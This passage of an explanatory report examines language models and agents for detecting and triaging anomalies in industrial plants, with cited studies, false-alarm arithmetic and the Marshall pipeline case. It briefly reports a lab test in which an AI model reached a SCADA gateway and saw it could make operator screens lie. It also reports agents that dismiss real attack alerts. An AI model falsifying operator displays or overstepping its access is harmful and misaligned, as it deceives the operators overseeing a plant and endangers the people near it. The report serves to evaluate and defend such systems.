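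The same figures also show how much of the test traffic was critical. GPT-4o made about 38.5 errors per 1,000 critical messages and was wrong on 1.58% of all messages, so critical messages must make up about 41% of the total. The same calculation for LightGBM gives 20%, but the two shares should be equal because Kong and colleagues state that every method had the same test set. The four trained methods also have macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 for normal and for critical messages) that are higher than their accuracy and critical F1 allow. At least some of the CIC figures must be wrong, so GPT-4o's lead on that dataset is poor evidence that it is the better detector. The LeMay figures are more consistent, and GPT-4o came last on that dataset. Both datasets also contain far more attack traffic than a working plant would, which makes the precision of all five methods look better than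 it would be in practice.

### Did the cited evidence drive the verdict?

A trained classifier gives a label and a score, whereas a language model can also give reasons. These reasons may have little to do with how the model reached its label, so Kong and colleagues tested them. After GPT-4o labeled a string, they sent it the string and label again and asked it to copy out the fields that supported the label. They also asked it to propose one change that would reverse the label, such as replacing function code 129 with 3. This second call could not change the original label.

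They then edited the strings and ran the classifier again.

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only the cited fields | Same verdict, with no drop in confidence, in 95.64% of cases |
| Remove the cited fields | Verdict reversed in 73.15% of cases |
| Remove them, "critical" verdicts only | Reversed in 95.27% |
| Remove them, "normal" verdicts only | Reversed in 44.19% |
| Make the one proposed change | Reversed in 23.43% |

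The cited fields usually did determine "critical" verdicts. "Normal" verdicts often stayed the same when the fields given as reasons were removed, understandably, since a message may be normal just because it contains nothing suspicious. The keep-only test is fairly easy to pass when a string has only six fields and the model may cite several of them.

The proposed changes did much worse. An operator might read in the record that a message would have been normal with a different function code, but about three times in four, GPT-4o would still have given the same verdict after the proposed change. She can therefore put some trust in the fields cited for an alarm, but little in the model's account of what would have changed its answer. The tests compare the explanation only with the model's own behaviour, so an explanation can pass them even when the model is wrong about what is happening in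 the plant.

### Explaining another detector's alert

The main alternative is to have a conventional program detect anomalies and pass its results to the language model. Woo and colleagues built such a system, called System-aware Contextual Digital Twin (SCDT). It relies on the fact that a rising tank level is normal when the inlet is open but suspicious when it is closed.

During training, the software cuts normal data into windows of 30 readings and groups them by the state of the pumps and valves at the start of each window. For each sensor and each combination of states, it finds the usual patterns and records the normal range of 13 features, including the minimum, maximum, average and the slope in each third of the window. GPT-5 mini then turns these ranges into short descriptions, such as that the level should fall steadily in a given state.

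When the plant is running, the program compares each new window with the patterns for the current pump and valve states. If the window fits one of them, or comes close enough, the program labels it "normal". Otherwise, it labels it "anomaly". A second call to GPT-5 mini includes the label, the equipment states, the expected behaviour and a summary of how the window differs. It leaves out the raw readings because Woo and colleagues consider language models too likely to make things up when working directly from long runs of numbers.

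The researchers show the result for the MV101 attack. The attack began about 1,750 seconds into the plotted data, and SCDT flagged this part of the plant continuously from about 1,830 seconds. At 2,000 seconds, GPT-5 mini described the tank level as rising, unstable and inconsistent with the states of MV101 and the pump P101, and named both components as suspect. The attackers had manipulated only MV101. An operator would have had two places to look, one of them correct, which is much more useful than an anomaly score. But this is a single example that the researchers chose, so it can't show how often the explanations are right.

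SCDT also has a third label, "ambiguous". If the current combination of pump and valve states never occurred in training, the program falls back on patterns it recorded for each pump or valve separately. If it has no such patterns, or none fits well enough, it labels the window ambiguous, and GPT-5 mini then decides whether the window is normal or anomalous.

GPT-5 mini can only explain the detector's clear verdicts, but in ambiguous cases the detector makes no decision and GPT-5 mini's verdict is final. If it answers "normal", that sensor raises no alert, though SCDT still alerts the operator if any other sensor looks abnormal. Woo and colleagues list among the system's merits that it explains alerts "without altering the detector's decisions", which applies only to the clear verdicts.

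Unfamiliar combinations are likely during restarts, repairs and attacks, when mistakes are especially harmful. The language model therefore has the most influence on the verdict when the plant has the fewest normal records to guide it. SCDT's F1 was 0.89 on SWaT, 0.58 on WADI and 0.73 on HAI, but these scores cover the whole system and don't separate out GPT-5 mini's verdicts. A plant could avoid the problem by sending every ambiguous case to the operator, with the model's opinion attached.

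### Adding manuals to the explanation

SCDT's explanations draw only on patterns in the data. *AXIS* (Dutta, 2025), a master's dissertation at the University of Glasgow, also uses documents. An autoencoder flags an anomaly in SWaT, and other software ranks the sensors, pumps and valves by how much each contributed. A search program then fetches documents about the top-ranked component and passes them to GPT-4o mini with the statistics. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model describes what happened, the possible causes, the likely effects downstream and what to do.

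The collection held 230 documents, including equipment specifications, descriptions of how the parts connect, and all 83 attack techniques from MITRE ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of methods that intruders have used against industrial systems. Dutta compared a plain search with one that filtered documents by component and by the attacker's probable aim. Scores ranged from 0, for wrong or invented information, to 2, for relevant and explicit information.

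| What was scored | Plain search | Filtered search |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the component | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| Physical effect | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Attack technique | 0.75 | 1.875 |

With the plain search, the explanation of the MV101 attack contained a vague warning that the tank might overfill or underfill. The filtered search led to the correct warning that a valve left open could cause flooding. The explanations were still weakest on physical effects, which are what an operator most needs to know.

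The scores cover only eight attacks, and in each the detector had already ranked the right component first. If the detector had picked the wrong one, the search would have fetched the wrong manual pages, and the explanation might have been just as fluent. The system also looks up an attack technique for every anomaly. It would presumably do this for a worn pump too, and an operator might then call the security team instead of a mechanic.

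### An agent that looks things up

Dutta's software runs the same searches in the same order for every alert, whereas an agent chooses each search based on the last result. In the MV101 case, a detector might raise an alert on the tank level, and the agent could query the historian, the manuals and the maintenance log.

The agent first queries the historian for the last hour of levels, flows and equipment states. In the invented tank from earlier, the level has risen 20 centimetres in six minutes with MV101 open and P101 off. That rise matches the inflow, so the level sensor is probably working. The agent still has to explain why the valve is open. It searches the control manual for the level at which the PLC should have closed the valve, and finds that the water has already passed it. Finally, it checks the maintenance log for work on MV101.

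If the log shows that a technician has booked a valve test for that hour, the agent might class the alert as harmless. If it shows no such work, the agent might recommend that the operator try to close the valve, start the pump and send someone to look. A detector lacks this kind of outside information, which could remove many false alarms. But the log could also mislead the agent, because the technician may have finished early or the valve may have jammed during the test, and in either case the tank will still overflow.

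The same mistake about the valve test does more harm when an agent performs triage than when it only recommends. An agent that only recommends leaves the alert on the operator's screen, so she can compare its advice with the plant. In triage, the agent may remove the alert, leaving her nothing to compare. Some agents can also operate equipment, which brings further risks.

The published work closest to this is the second half of Sadeghi Gougheri and Sun's system. For each event, a program collects the latest measurements from the affected point and its neighbours in the grid. A language model then names a probable cause and recommends a response. For an attack, its recommendations included isolating the suspect measurement, leaving it out when calculating the grid's state and auditing the access logs. For a load spike, it suggested checking the meters and using stored energy. The advice is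 sensible, but the researchers did not score the causes or recommendations for accuracy. The test also can't show whether an agent would collect the right evidence, because a fixed program chose it.

### Language models that build the detector

A language model can also work before monitoring starts. The rules that Abshari and colleagues extracted from testbed manuals are one example. Zhang and colleagues' ISTGPT uses GPT-4o to map the whole plant. The model uses operating data, technical documents and diagrams to identify which sensors and actuators affect which others. For the tank, such a map might link MV101 to the level sensor, LIT101. Further calls to GPT-4o check the map against the documents and send back corrections, in up to 17 rounds for SWaT and 23 for WADI. A neural network then uses the map to learn normal behaviour.

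Building the map took 3.8 minutes for SWaT and 6.7 for WADI. The language model is not used after that, and the neural network can process about 7,000 sets of readings a second. A slow or unavailable language model therefore can't delay an alert. But its mistakes persist because they become part of the detector. Leaving out the checking stage cut F1 by 50.5% on average, and replacing GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5 lowered the SWaT score from 0.95 to 0.73. Engineers can, however, inspect and correct the map before relying on it, which they can't do with an explanation produced during an emergency.

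Agents can also choose the detector. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) divided this job among several agents in *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better*. One searches research papers and the web and writes a procedure. Another examines samples of the data. A third proposes several detection methods with their settings, and a small neural network estimates, without running any of them, which will work best. The last agent writes the code, runs it and tries to fix any errors.

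On SWaT, the chosen detectors had an average AUC of 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing. An earlier agent system, AD-AGENT, scored 0.58. Without the network that ranked the language model's proposals, the new system's score fell to 0.60, so the proposals varied a great deal in quality. The network was trained on 200 trial runs on four other datasets and sometimes chose badly. On one set of images, it picked a method that did worse than the average proposal.

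Across all the datasets, 78% of runs produced working code, and a run took about five minutes, whereas an engineer might spend days on the same job. A failed run matters little because the plant isn't yet relying on the code. Code that runs but rests on a false assumption about the plant is more dangerous. Yu and colleagues advise that experts check the generated detectors before deployment.

### Getting data out of the plant

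GPT-4o and similar models usually run in the cloud, so the data must leave the plant network to reach them. A connection that carries readings out might also let an intruder send commands in. This is one reason to keep language models on business networks, where CISA's table places them, and to give them exported copies of the data.

The strictest way to export data is through a data diode, a device that physically carries signals in only one direction. An optical fibre runs from a light source on the plant side to a light sensor on the business side. Because the business side has no light source and the plant side has no sensor, the diode can't carry a signal back, whatever software an attacker installs on the business side. A firewall that permits only outgoing connections gives weaker protection because replies still return through those connections.

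Most network programs need the receiver to confirm that data have arrived, but a diode blocks that confirmation. Software on the plant side therefore reads the historian as usual and sends the values without waiting for a reply. Software on the other side stores them in a second historian. Because the receiver can't request lost values, the sender may transmit everything more than once or add error-correcting data.

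An agent on the business side then queries the copy. It can easily reach manuals and work orders, which are often on the business network already, but it can't request a fresh reading from a PLC or any signal left out of the export. If the export carries fewer readings than the historian holds, the copy may miss brief events. The agent's advice appears on a separate screen, and the operator enters any command herself. The diode prevents the agent from sending commands to the plant by that route, but the operator can still follow bad advice.

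Kong and colleagues designed their detector to listen passively and send no commands. But it sends a description of every message to an outside company, and they leave the question of privacy to others. A plant could keep the data in-house by running a language model on its own server, but it would have to maintain the hardware and might have to accept a less capable model.

### How late the answer arrives

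A plant's state changes while a language model is preparing its response. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, Du and Chan (2026) treat the model as a slow component on a network, with its response time as a delay and a failed call as a lost message. They conclude that a conventional controller, working in milliseconds, should keep the process stable, while the language model supervises it over seconds or minutes.

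After removing unusually slow calls, those over about 1.585 seconds, Kong and colleagues measured a median of 0.91 seconds per message, with 99% of calls under 1.51 seconds. The figures therefore don't show how long the longest delays were. Whether a delay is acceptable depends on the process. With the inlet open and the pump off, the invented tank rises by half a millimetre in 0.91 seconds, too little to matter to an operator. In the 170 seconds that the power-grid detector took on average to detect an attack, it would rise by more than 9 centimetres. On a real grid, where protective relays disconnect faulty lines in a fraction of a second, either delay would be far too long for emergency protection.

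Volume is a bigger obstacle to using a language model as the detector. Suppose a network carries ten Modbus messages a second. At 0.91 seconds per message, about nine calls would have to run in parallel all day. Kong and colleagues put the cost at $0.42 to $1.42 per thousand messages, or about $360 to $1,230 a day for this network. A model that only explains alerts would make far fewer calls. In the earlier example of about 14 false alarms a day, it would need only a few dozen calls a day, even if each explanation took several. At that volume, a plant could use a slower, more capable model.

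Calls to the language model will sometimes fail. In Du and Chan's scheme, the controller then keeps the last settings it received. Keeping the last output is reasonable for a tank's target level but dangerous for triage, because the last verdict may have been "normal". Any alert the model fails to sort should go directly to the operator.

### What plants use today

Commercial products have begun to appear. Dragos, an industrial security company, has a product called EmberAI, and agents from Schneider, NVIDIA and HPE date from October 2026. Few plants seem to use such agents yet. In a vendor-sponsored survey by the research firm Takepoint, 5.0% of respondents reported having agentic AI in production. The true share could be lower, since vendors benefit when adoption looks high. "In production" could also describe either an agent that drafts shift reports or one that dismisses alerts.

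## How often is an alert false, and what do false alarms cost?

When real anomalies are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alerts. The share of alerts that are false depends on the recall, the base rate and the false-positive rate, which is the share of normal cases the detector wrongly flags.

### The example plant

Suppose a plant has one detector that makes a decision every minute. One minute in 10,000 is truly anomalous. The detector flags 90% of the anomalous minutes and 1% of the normal ones. A day has 1,440 minutes, so on average 0.144 of them are anomalous and almost all the rest are normal. The operator can therefore expect, each day,

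true alerts = 0.144 × 0.90 ≈ 0.13

false alerts = 1,439.86 × 0.01 ≈ 14.4

Only about 0.9% of her alerts are real. She gets a real one roughly every eight days, and about 111 false ones for each.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer for any detector:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

where r is the recall, b the base rate and f the false-positive rate. People often take a 1% false-positive rate to mean that 99% of alerts are right. But the 1% is a share of normal minutes, and there are 9,999 of those for every anomalous one. The alert does carry information, since it raises the chance of an anomaly ninetyfold, from 0.01% to 0.9%. It just starts from a very low figure.

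Axelsson (1999) made this argument about detectors of computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in their performance. His later journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the required rate may sometimes be too low to achieve. Changing one number at a time in the example plant shows why the false-alarm rate limits performance.

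| Change | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 0.9% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 14.4 | 1.0% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.1% | 1.4 | 8.3% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.009% | 0.13 | 50% |
| Base rate rises to 12.1%, as in the SWaT test data | 12.7 | 93% |

Perfect recall would barely reduce the share of alerts that are false. Even at the 0.1% false-positive rate that Blakely imposed in his evaluation, a tenth of the example plant's, 11 alerts in 12 would still be false. The same detector would look excellent on SWaT because attacks are frequent there.

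The example assumes a base rate of 1 in 10,000, but few operators can know the true rate at their plant. It also counts each minute separately, although anomalies last longer than that. If each one lasted an hour, the same base rate would mean one anomaly about every 14 months. False alerts also come in runs, such as when a sensor drifts. Software can merge a run into a single notice, so the operator might see far fewer than 14 a day. But it would merge real alerts as well, so precision would not necessarily improve.

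Another remedy is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. A crude version for the example plant would be to respond only when the detector flags two minutes in a row. This would raise precision to about 45% if the detector's errors in successive minutes were independent, because it would then flag only one normal pair in 10,000, against 81% of anomalous pairs. Successive errors are seldom independent, however. A worn sensor or a new pump that causes a false alert at 10:00 will probably cause another at 10:01, so the second alert adds little evidence.

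### The same arithmetic for a language model

Headline accuracy can hide this problem. When Kong and colleagues had GPT-4o label Modbus messages as normal or critical, it was right on 98.22% of the LeMay dataset and caught essentially every critical message. The false-positive rate, which they did not report, follows from their other figures:

1. GPT-4o was wrong on 1.78% of all messages, and with a recall of 1.0000 these errors were all false alarms.
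2. An F1 of 0.9838 and a recall of 1 give a precision of 0.968, or about 33 false alarms for every 1,000 critical messages.
3. Critical messages must then make up about 54% of the test set and normal ones 46%.
4. The false-positive rate is 1.78 / 46, or about 3.9%.

If one message in 10,000 were critical, as in the example plant, precision would be about 0.26%, or roughly one real alert in 390. A network carrying ten messages a second would produce about 33,000 false alerts a day.

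This estimate is calculated from the paper's figures, not measured, and it assumes that the error rates would carry over to a working plant. They may not, because everyday traffic could be more regular than the test recordings or contain legitimate commands that the recordings lack. The researchers also wrote the prompt to favour caution, so some of the false alarms are by design.

LightGBM, the best of the trained methods on this dataset, had a false-positive rate of about 0.15%. At the same base rate, its precision would be about 6%, which is still poor but more than 20 times better than GPT-4o's. Kong and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of method, using conventional models to screen out the obviously harmless traffic. If LightGBM did the screening, the share of critical messages among those reaching GPT-4o would rise from 0.01% to about 6%. If the two models' errors were unrelated,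 about 63% of the messages that both flagged would be critical. However, both use nearly the same few fields of each message, so they may well flag the same harmless messages.

### What the operator loses

The most obvious problem is the time it takes to check alerts. If the operator needs ten minutes for each one, she spends about two hours and twenty minutes a day on alerts at the example plant, or more than 18 hours for each real anomaly the detector finds. Ten minutes is a guess, but checking an alert is likely to take longer than responding to an ordinary alarm. When an alarm goes off at 90% full, she knows which tank to look at and roughly what to do, but with an anomaly score of 4.0 she knows neither and has to work out what is wrong, if anything, before she can act.

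While an operator checks a false alarm, she isn't watching the rest of the plant. Zhou's doctoral thesis at the University of Alberta, *Advanced Methods for Alarm Monitoring and Alarm Flood Analysis* (2021), describes how nuisance alarms distract operators with incorrect indications. It attributes the growth in alarms partly to computerised control systems, which make new alarms easy to set up. Anomaly detectors may add to the problem for the same reason, since an engineer can run one on every pump.

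False alerts also lead people to ignore the detector. An operator who dismissed every alert in the example plant without looking would be right more than 99% of the time, but would miss every anomaly the detector had found. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on sorting computer security alerts with several language-model agents, cites the well-known breach at the US retailer Target as an example of warnings lost in noise. Security software had raised alerts, but they did not prevent the breach.

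A false alert may also lead to an unnecessary shutdown. The example plant's detector raises about 5,260 false alerts a year. Even if the operator recognised 99% of them as false and stopped the plant only for the rest, there would be about 53 unnecessary shutdowns a year, or about one a week. Each would interrupt supply and bring the risks of a restart. Weighing these shutdowns against missed faults is a separate problem, but stopping the plant at every alert would be unworkable.

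### How many alarms can one operator handle?

The process industries have been limiting ordinary alarms for decades. The two usual references are Publication 191 of EEMUA, a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard for managing alarms. According to the control-systems maker Honeywell (2005), EEMUA's 1999 guide recommended an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the ten minutes after an upset. Reising, Downs and Bayn (2004) studied the second limit, which some in the industry had questioned, and concluded that it fits the limits of human cognition. EEMUA published the guide's fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, in November 2024.

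Emerson, another supplier, lists typical performance targets for each operator. An average of one or two alarms every ten minutes, or fewer than 288 a day, is acceptable, and more than 432 a day calls for action. Fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods should contain more than ten alarms. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, plants often copy such targets directly from EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682.

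More than ten alarms in ten minutes is also a common definition of an alarm flood, a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them. The flood ends only when the rate falls below five alarms in ten minutes, according to the definition that the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) reproduces from the two references.

Actual plants have often been far above the limits. The Energy Institute (2011), a British professional body, published these comparisons:

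| | Alarms a day (average) | Busiest 10 minutes | Alarms standing at any time (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEMUA limit | 144 | 10 | 9 |
| Oil and gas | 1,200 | 220 | 50 |
| Petrochemicals | 1,500 | 180 | 100 |
| Power | 2,000 | 350 | 65 |
| Other | 900 | 180 | 35 |

At the peak rate for power plants, a new alarm arrives every 1.7 seconds, faster than anyone can read them. The figures are at least 15 years old, and many plants may have improved since.

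The example plant's detector raises 14.4 false alerts a day, a tenth of the 144 alarms that EEMUA allows. Ten such detectors would use up the whole allowance, leaving no room for the control system's ordinary alarms. False alerts can also come in bursts that a daily average hides. If a new pump pushes the anomaly score over the threshold every minute, one detector produces ten alerts in ten minutes, and one more alarm in that time would count as a flood.

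Operators faced too many alarms during the emergency at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, where an explosion occurred on 24 July 1994. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by the British safety regulator HSE, lists this among the failings and says it made the operators' response less effective. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and the screens gave no overview of the process that might have helped the operators work out what was happening. They tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

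The alarms at Milford Haven may have been correct, since one failure can push dozens of readings past their limits. Each additional alarm then gives operators little new information. The case is therefore evidence about the number of alarms, and it applies to detectors because operators must also attend to their alerts. It also shows the danger of pressing operators too hard to avoid shutdowns.

### What practitioners say

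Researchers have published many detectors for industrial plants, but plants seldom use them. To find out why, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) held 18 semi-structured interviews (prepared questions with room for follow-up) with people who worked on protecting industrial control systems, and reported them in *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*. Their earlier poster, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, lists engineers, vendors and consultants among the participants, so the answers don't come only from people who watch the alarm screen.

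The interviewees described three kinds of work: setting up the system that raises alarms, diagnosing and responding to alarms, and analysing past alarms to improve the rules. They often struggled with work other than detection, especially diagnosis. The barriers to adopting AI included limited data collection, regulatory requirements and low trust in vendors' technology. Fung and colleagues recommend building AI tools for diagnosis and running interactive pilot projects in which practitioners can see how a tool works before relying on it.

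Eighteen interviews can show which problems exist but not how common each one is, and low trust in vendors may not result from false alarms. Still, the emphasis on diagnosis makes sense, because a plant that already has more alarms than it can investigate gains little from another detector and more from a tool that shortens each investigation.

The poster also reports tests of eight conventional attribution methods, which estimate the sensor or actuator responsible for an alert, on more than 200 simulated attacks on a chemical plant. Several worked well, and combining them worked better still. But they were less accurate early in an attack and when the attacker had manipulated a component with only two states, such as a valve that is either open or shut. An operator who gets the wrong component name may spend her ten minutes in the wrong part of the plant.

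### Does triage by a language model reduce the load?

*CORTEX* mentions two security companies, Radiant Security and Dropzone AI, that advertise big gains in speed from agents that investigate alerts. Measured results from computer security support part of these claims. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model that took the combined output of several detectors and decided which alerts an analyst should see. For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the underlying events and background on the people and devices involved, such as someone's role, usual hours and on-call status.

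Of the 114 alerts raised after a warm-up period, 49 counted as false, or 32.7 a day. The model closed about 90% of these false alerts, leaving around three a day, but it also closed many alerts about real attacks. Eight of the 49 had some connection with an attack that began during the warm-up, so a few of them may have deserved attention.

Results depend heavily on the model. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested three models on alerts from two public network datasets. The table shows how many of the false alerts each model recognised.

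| Model | TII-SRC-23 | CIC-IDS2017 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Nearly all | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 of 50 | 27 of 30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 32 of 50 | 14 of 30 |

GPT-4o mini tended to mistake harmless alerts for threats, so an analyst would still have had much of the original work to do. GPT-5's perfect score on the second set is encouraging, but 30 alerts are too few to rule out an error rate of nearly 10%.

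If a model also closed 90% of the false alerts in the example plant, the operator would see 1.4 of them a day instead of 14.4. At ten minutes each, checking them would take her about a quarter of an hour a day instead of over two hours. But even if the model kept every real alert, 11 of every 12 that reached her would still be false, so she would not have much more reason to trust the next one.

It is uncertain whether a model could close 90% in a plant. In the security experiment, 57% of the alerts were real before the model processed them, compared with 0.9% in the example plant. Facts such as a person's working hours are also easy for a language model to use. A plant's equivalent would be work orders and shift logs, which explain only some false alerts. In the Sherlock power-grid data, harmless events of the kind a log might record caused only about a third of GeCo's false alarms.

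Older methods can also reduce the load. *CORTEX* describes several systems that reported meaningful savings while missing few real threats. One of them, AACT, learned from analysts' past decisions and closed harmless alerts automatically. A security centre makes enough decisions to train such a system, but a plant with one real alert a week would have very few examples of what not to close. A simpler option is to raise the detector's threshold, which also removes false alerts but loses some real ones. To judge whether a language model is worth adding, a plant should compare it with a higher threshold that leaves the same number of false alerts, and count how many real anomalies each keeps.

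## How are real anomalies missed, and what does a language model change?

A real anomaly is missed when the detector raises no alert, or when a person or a language model dismisses the alert. The operator gets no warning in either case, but a dismissed alert leaves a record that someone can check later. When the detector raises no alert, the logs look just like those from normal operation.

A language model that only sorts alerts can't catch anomalies the detector didn't flag, and it can miss others by dismissing true alerts.

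### Recall multiplies along the chain

The share of anomalies that reach the operator is

overall recall = detector's recall × share of true alerts that triage keeps

Suppose the example plant adds a language model that keeps 95% of the true alerts and dismisses 90% of the false ones.

| Per year | Detector alone | With triage |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts reaching the operator | 47.3 | 44.9 |
| False alerts reaching the operator | 5,260 | 526 |
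| Precision | 0.9% | 7.9% |
| Anomalous minutes missed | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| Share of anomalous minutes missed | 10% | 14.5% |

The plant gets fewer false alerts but misses about 8 anomalous minutes a year instead of 5. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens during the missed minutes.

The multiplication is exact if the 95% was measured on this detector's true alerts. More often, the 95% comes from testing the language model on a separate set of anomalies, and multiplying then assumes that the two stages err independently. Suppose the model would fail on 5% of all anomalies. The total share missed stays at 10% if the detector also misses all of those, and rises to 15% if the detector catches them all.

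Dependence between the model's errors matters more when one fault sets off several alerts. If the model had an independent 5% chance of dismissing each of ten alerts, it would almost never dismiss all ten. But if it dismisses the first alert as harmless 5% of the time and then applies the same explanation to the other nine, it has a 5% chance of dismissing all ten.

### Why a detector stays silent

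Some faults develop too slowly for a detector to catch. Suppose the invented tank, with a floor area of 50 square metres, leaks half a cubic metre an hour. The level drops by an extra centimetre an hour, or less than 0.2 millimetres a minute, while the detector's usual error is a centimetre. A forecasting model also bases each prediction on recent readings, which already include the loss, so the error never builds up. Adding up the inflow and outflow over a day would show 12 cubic metres missing, though a flow meter with a small constant error would produce the same gap. If engineers regularly update the detector to follow drift, it may come to treat the leak as normal.

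Other faults are missing from the training data or mislabeled in it. If a valve was already leaking when engineers recorded "normal" operation, the detector will treat the leak as normal. Rarely used equipment settings cause a similar problem. SCDT, the detector that Woo and colleagues built, flagged 83% of the attack data on SWaT but only 62% on HAI and 43% on WADI. They attribute the lower figures to the many combinations of pump and valve states in those two plants. Each combination had few normal records, so the detector's estimates of its normal range were unreliable.

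The readings may also be false because a gauge has stuck, as at Buncefield, or because an attacker can falsify them. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes a laboratory test in which an AI model gained access to a SCADA gateway with live connections to 14 devices. The model recognised that it could send them commands and "make the operator screens lie". An agent that investigates an alert by querying the historian may receive the same false values as the detector, so its agreement adds little evidence. A second sensor on a separate connection, or a person looking into the tank, provides better evidence.

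### The alarms at Marshall

A detector can also work correctly and still fail to prevent an accident, because people explain its alerts away. On 25 July 2010, Enbridge's Line 6B oil pipeline ruptured in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan. Operators in the control room in Edmonton, Canada, received alarms within seconds but took more than 17 hours to realise what had happened, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

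The pipe broke at 17:58, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Three alarms appeared almost at once. By 18:03, leak-detection software had found a large imbalance in the volume of oil and raised a severe alarm. An analyst attributed it to column separation, a vapour bubble in a pipe that isn't completely full. The alarm cleared within minutes because the oil had stopped flowing, and the operators stopped worrying, although the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero.

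The next shift restarted the line at 04:04, and the leak alarm returned eight minutes later. Enbridge's procedures required a shutdown if the operator couldn't clear column separation within ten minutes. The shift leader and the analyst told the operator to keep pumping, and a colleague mentioned a draft procedure that allowed more time. Oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the receiving terminal had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. The operator said that either the line had drained or it was leaking.

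The operator stopped the first restart after an hour. In a call with the supervisor, the analyst said the missing oil was filling the empty section, and called the alarm "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation. The supervisor suggested trying again. The second restart, at 07:20, lasted half an hour and went no better, and the operator said, "Something about this feels wrong."

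After another change of shift, a regional manager approved a third start. He reasoned that somebody would have noticed a rupture and phoned. Residents had been calling the emergency services about the smell since the previous evening, but a gas utility worker did not phone the control room until 11:17. Staff began closing valves within five minutes.

The line had released about 843,000 gallons (3.2 million litres), 81% of it during the two restarts. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms, and the clean-up cost more than $767 million.

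Column separation plausibly explained the low pressure, the alarms and even the missing oil. It also gave staff a reason to distrust the leak detector, so further alarms did little to change their minds. Some evidence went against it, though. The land around Marshall is fairly flat, and column separation usually occurs where a pipeline changes height. The oil also never filled the supposed gap.

The same control centre had made this mistake before. The Tyee (2012), a Canadian news site, quotes the NTSB's account of a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, when staff blamed column separation and instrument error and pumped oil into the broken line for more than an hour. In response, Enbridge adopted the ten-minute limit for confirming a harmless explanation, but staff overrode it at Marshall.

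No language model was involved, but an agent could make the same mistake. The records of the shutdown and of a valve closed for an inspection were accurate, and they made column separation seem more likely. A similar time limit might help with agents. Before dismissing an alert, the agent would have to predict the next readings on the assumption that nothing is wrong, and the software would reopen the alert if the actual readings differed.

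### How often do language models dismiss real alerts?

The best measurements come from office computer security, where attacks leave different traces from those in a plant. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the language model that closed about 90% of false alerts also missed 31% to 44% of the attacks it was shown. If the example plant's model missed the same share of the anomalies it was shown, the plant would miss 38% to 50% of all its anomalies, or 20 to 26 anomalous minutes a year.

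Results look better in smaller tests. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept all 50 real alerts in one dataset, and both it and GPT-5 kept 4 of 5 in another. Five alerts are far too few to estimate a miss rate, and even with 50 out of 50 kept, the true miss rate could be as high as about 7%. For comparison, *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate security incidents, says experienced human analysts detect about 85% to 90% of real attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms.

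In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) examined why agents dismiss real attacks. They gave agents 1,247 alerts from a recorded office network, of which 225 came from an attack, and let them search the logs. The agents used five common methods, including a single quick investigation, a majority vote over several investigations, and a review of their own verdict. With each method, the agents missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

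Empty searches were one cause of missed attacks. When the agent's searches returned no records, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. But an empty result may only mean the agent searched for the wrong thing. In a plant, an agent might find no record of a pump fault because the technician hasn't written it up yet.

Asking the agent to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but reversed 79 correct ones, and another corrected 25 but reversed 132. Tsegai and colleagues found that during review the agent often reinterpreted evidence it already had instead of looking for more.

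They then built a system that divides the work among three agents. The first collects evidence and commits to a verdict, the second challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and the third decides, with a stricter standard for dismissing an alert than for passing it on. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to a human.

That is a large improvement, but the test was narrow. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A simple filter that forwarded only the alerts from those two rules, without using a language model, would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. The result is therefore little evidence of how well a language model would handle unfamiliar attacks, and even less of how it would handle mechanical faults such as worn bearings.

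### Wrong diagnoses on industrial data

In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) had seven current language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, diagnose 150 runs of the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. Twenty-five runs were normal, and each of the rest contained one of five faults. Each model received a numerical summary of the plant's 52 variables and a description of the possible faults. It diagnosed each run once on its own and once after seeing the verdict of a conventional classifier, which Kim calls the specialist.

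The specialist was right in 83.3% of runs. The language models averaged 64.7% alone and 77.4% with the specialist's verdict, so the verdict helped, but they would have been right more often if they had always copied it. Kim's counts also allow accuracy to be calculated separately for normal runs and faults.

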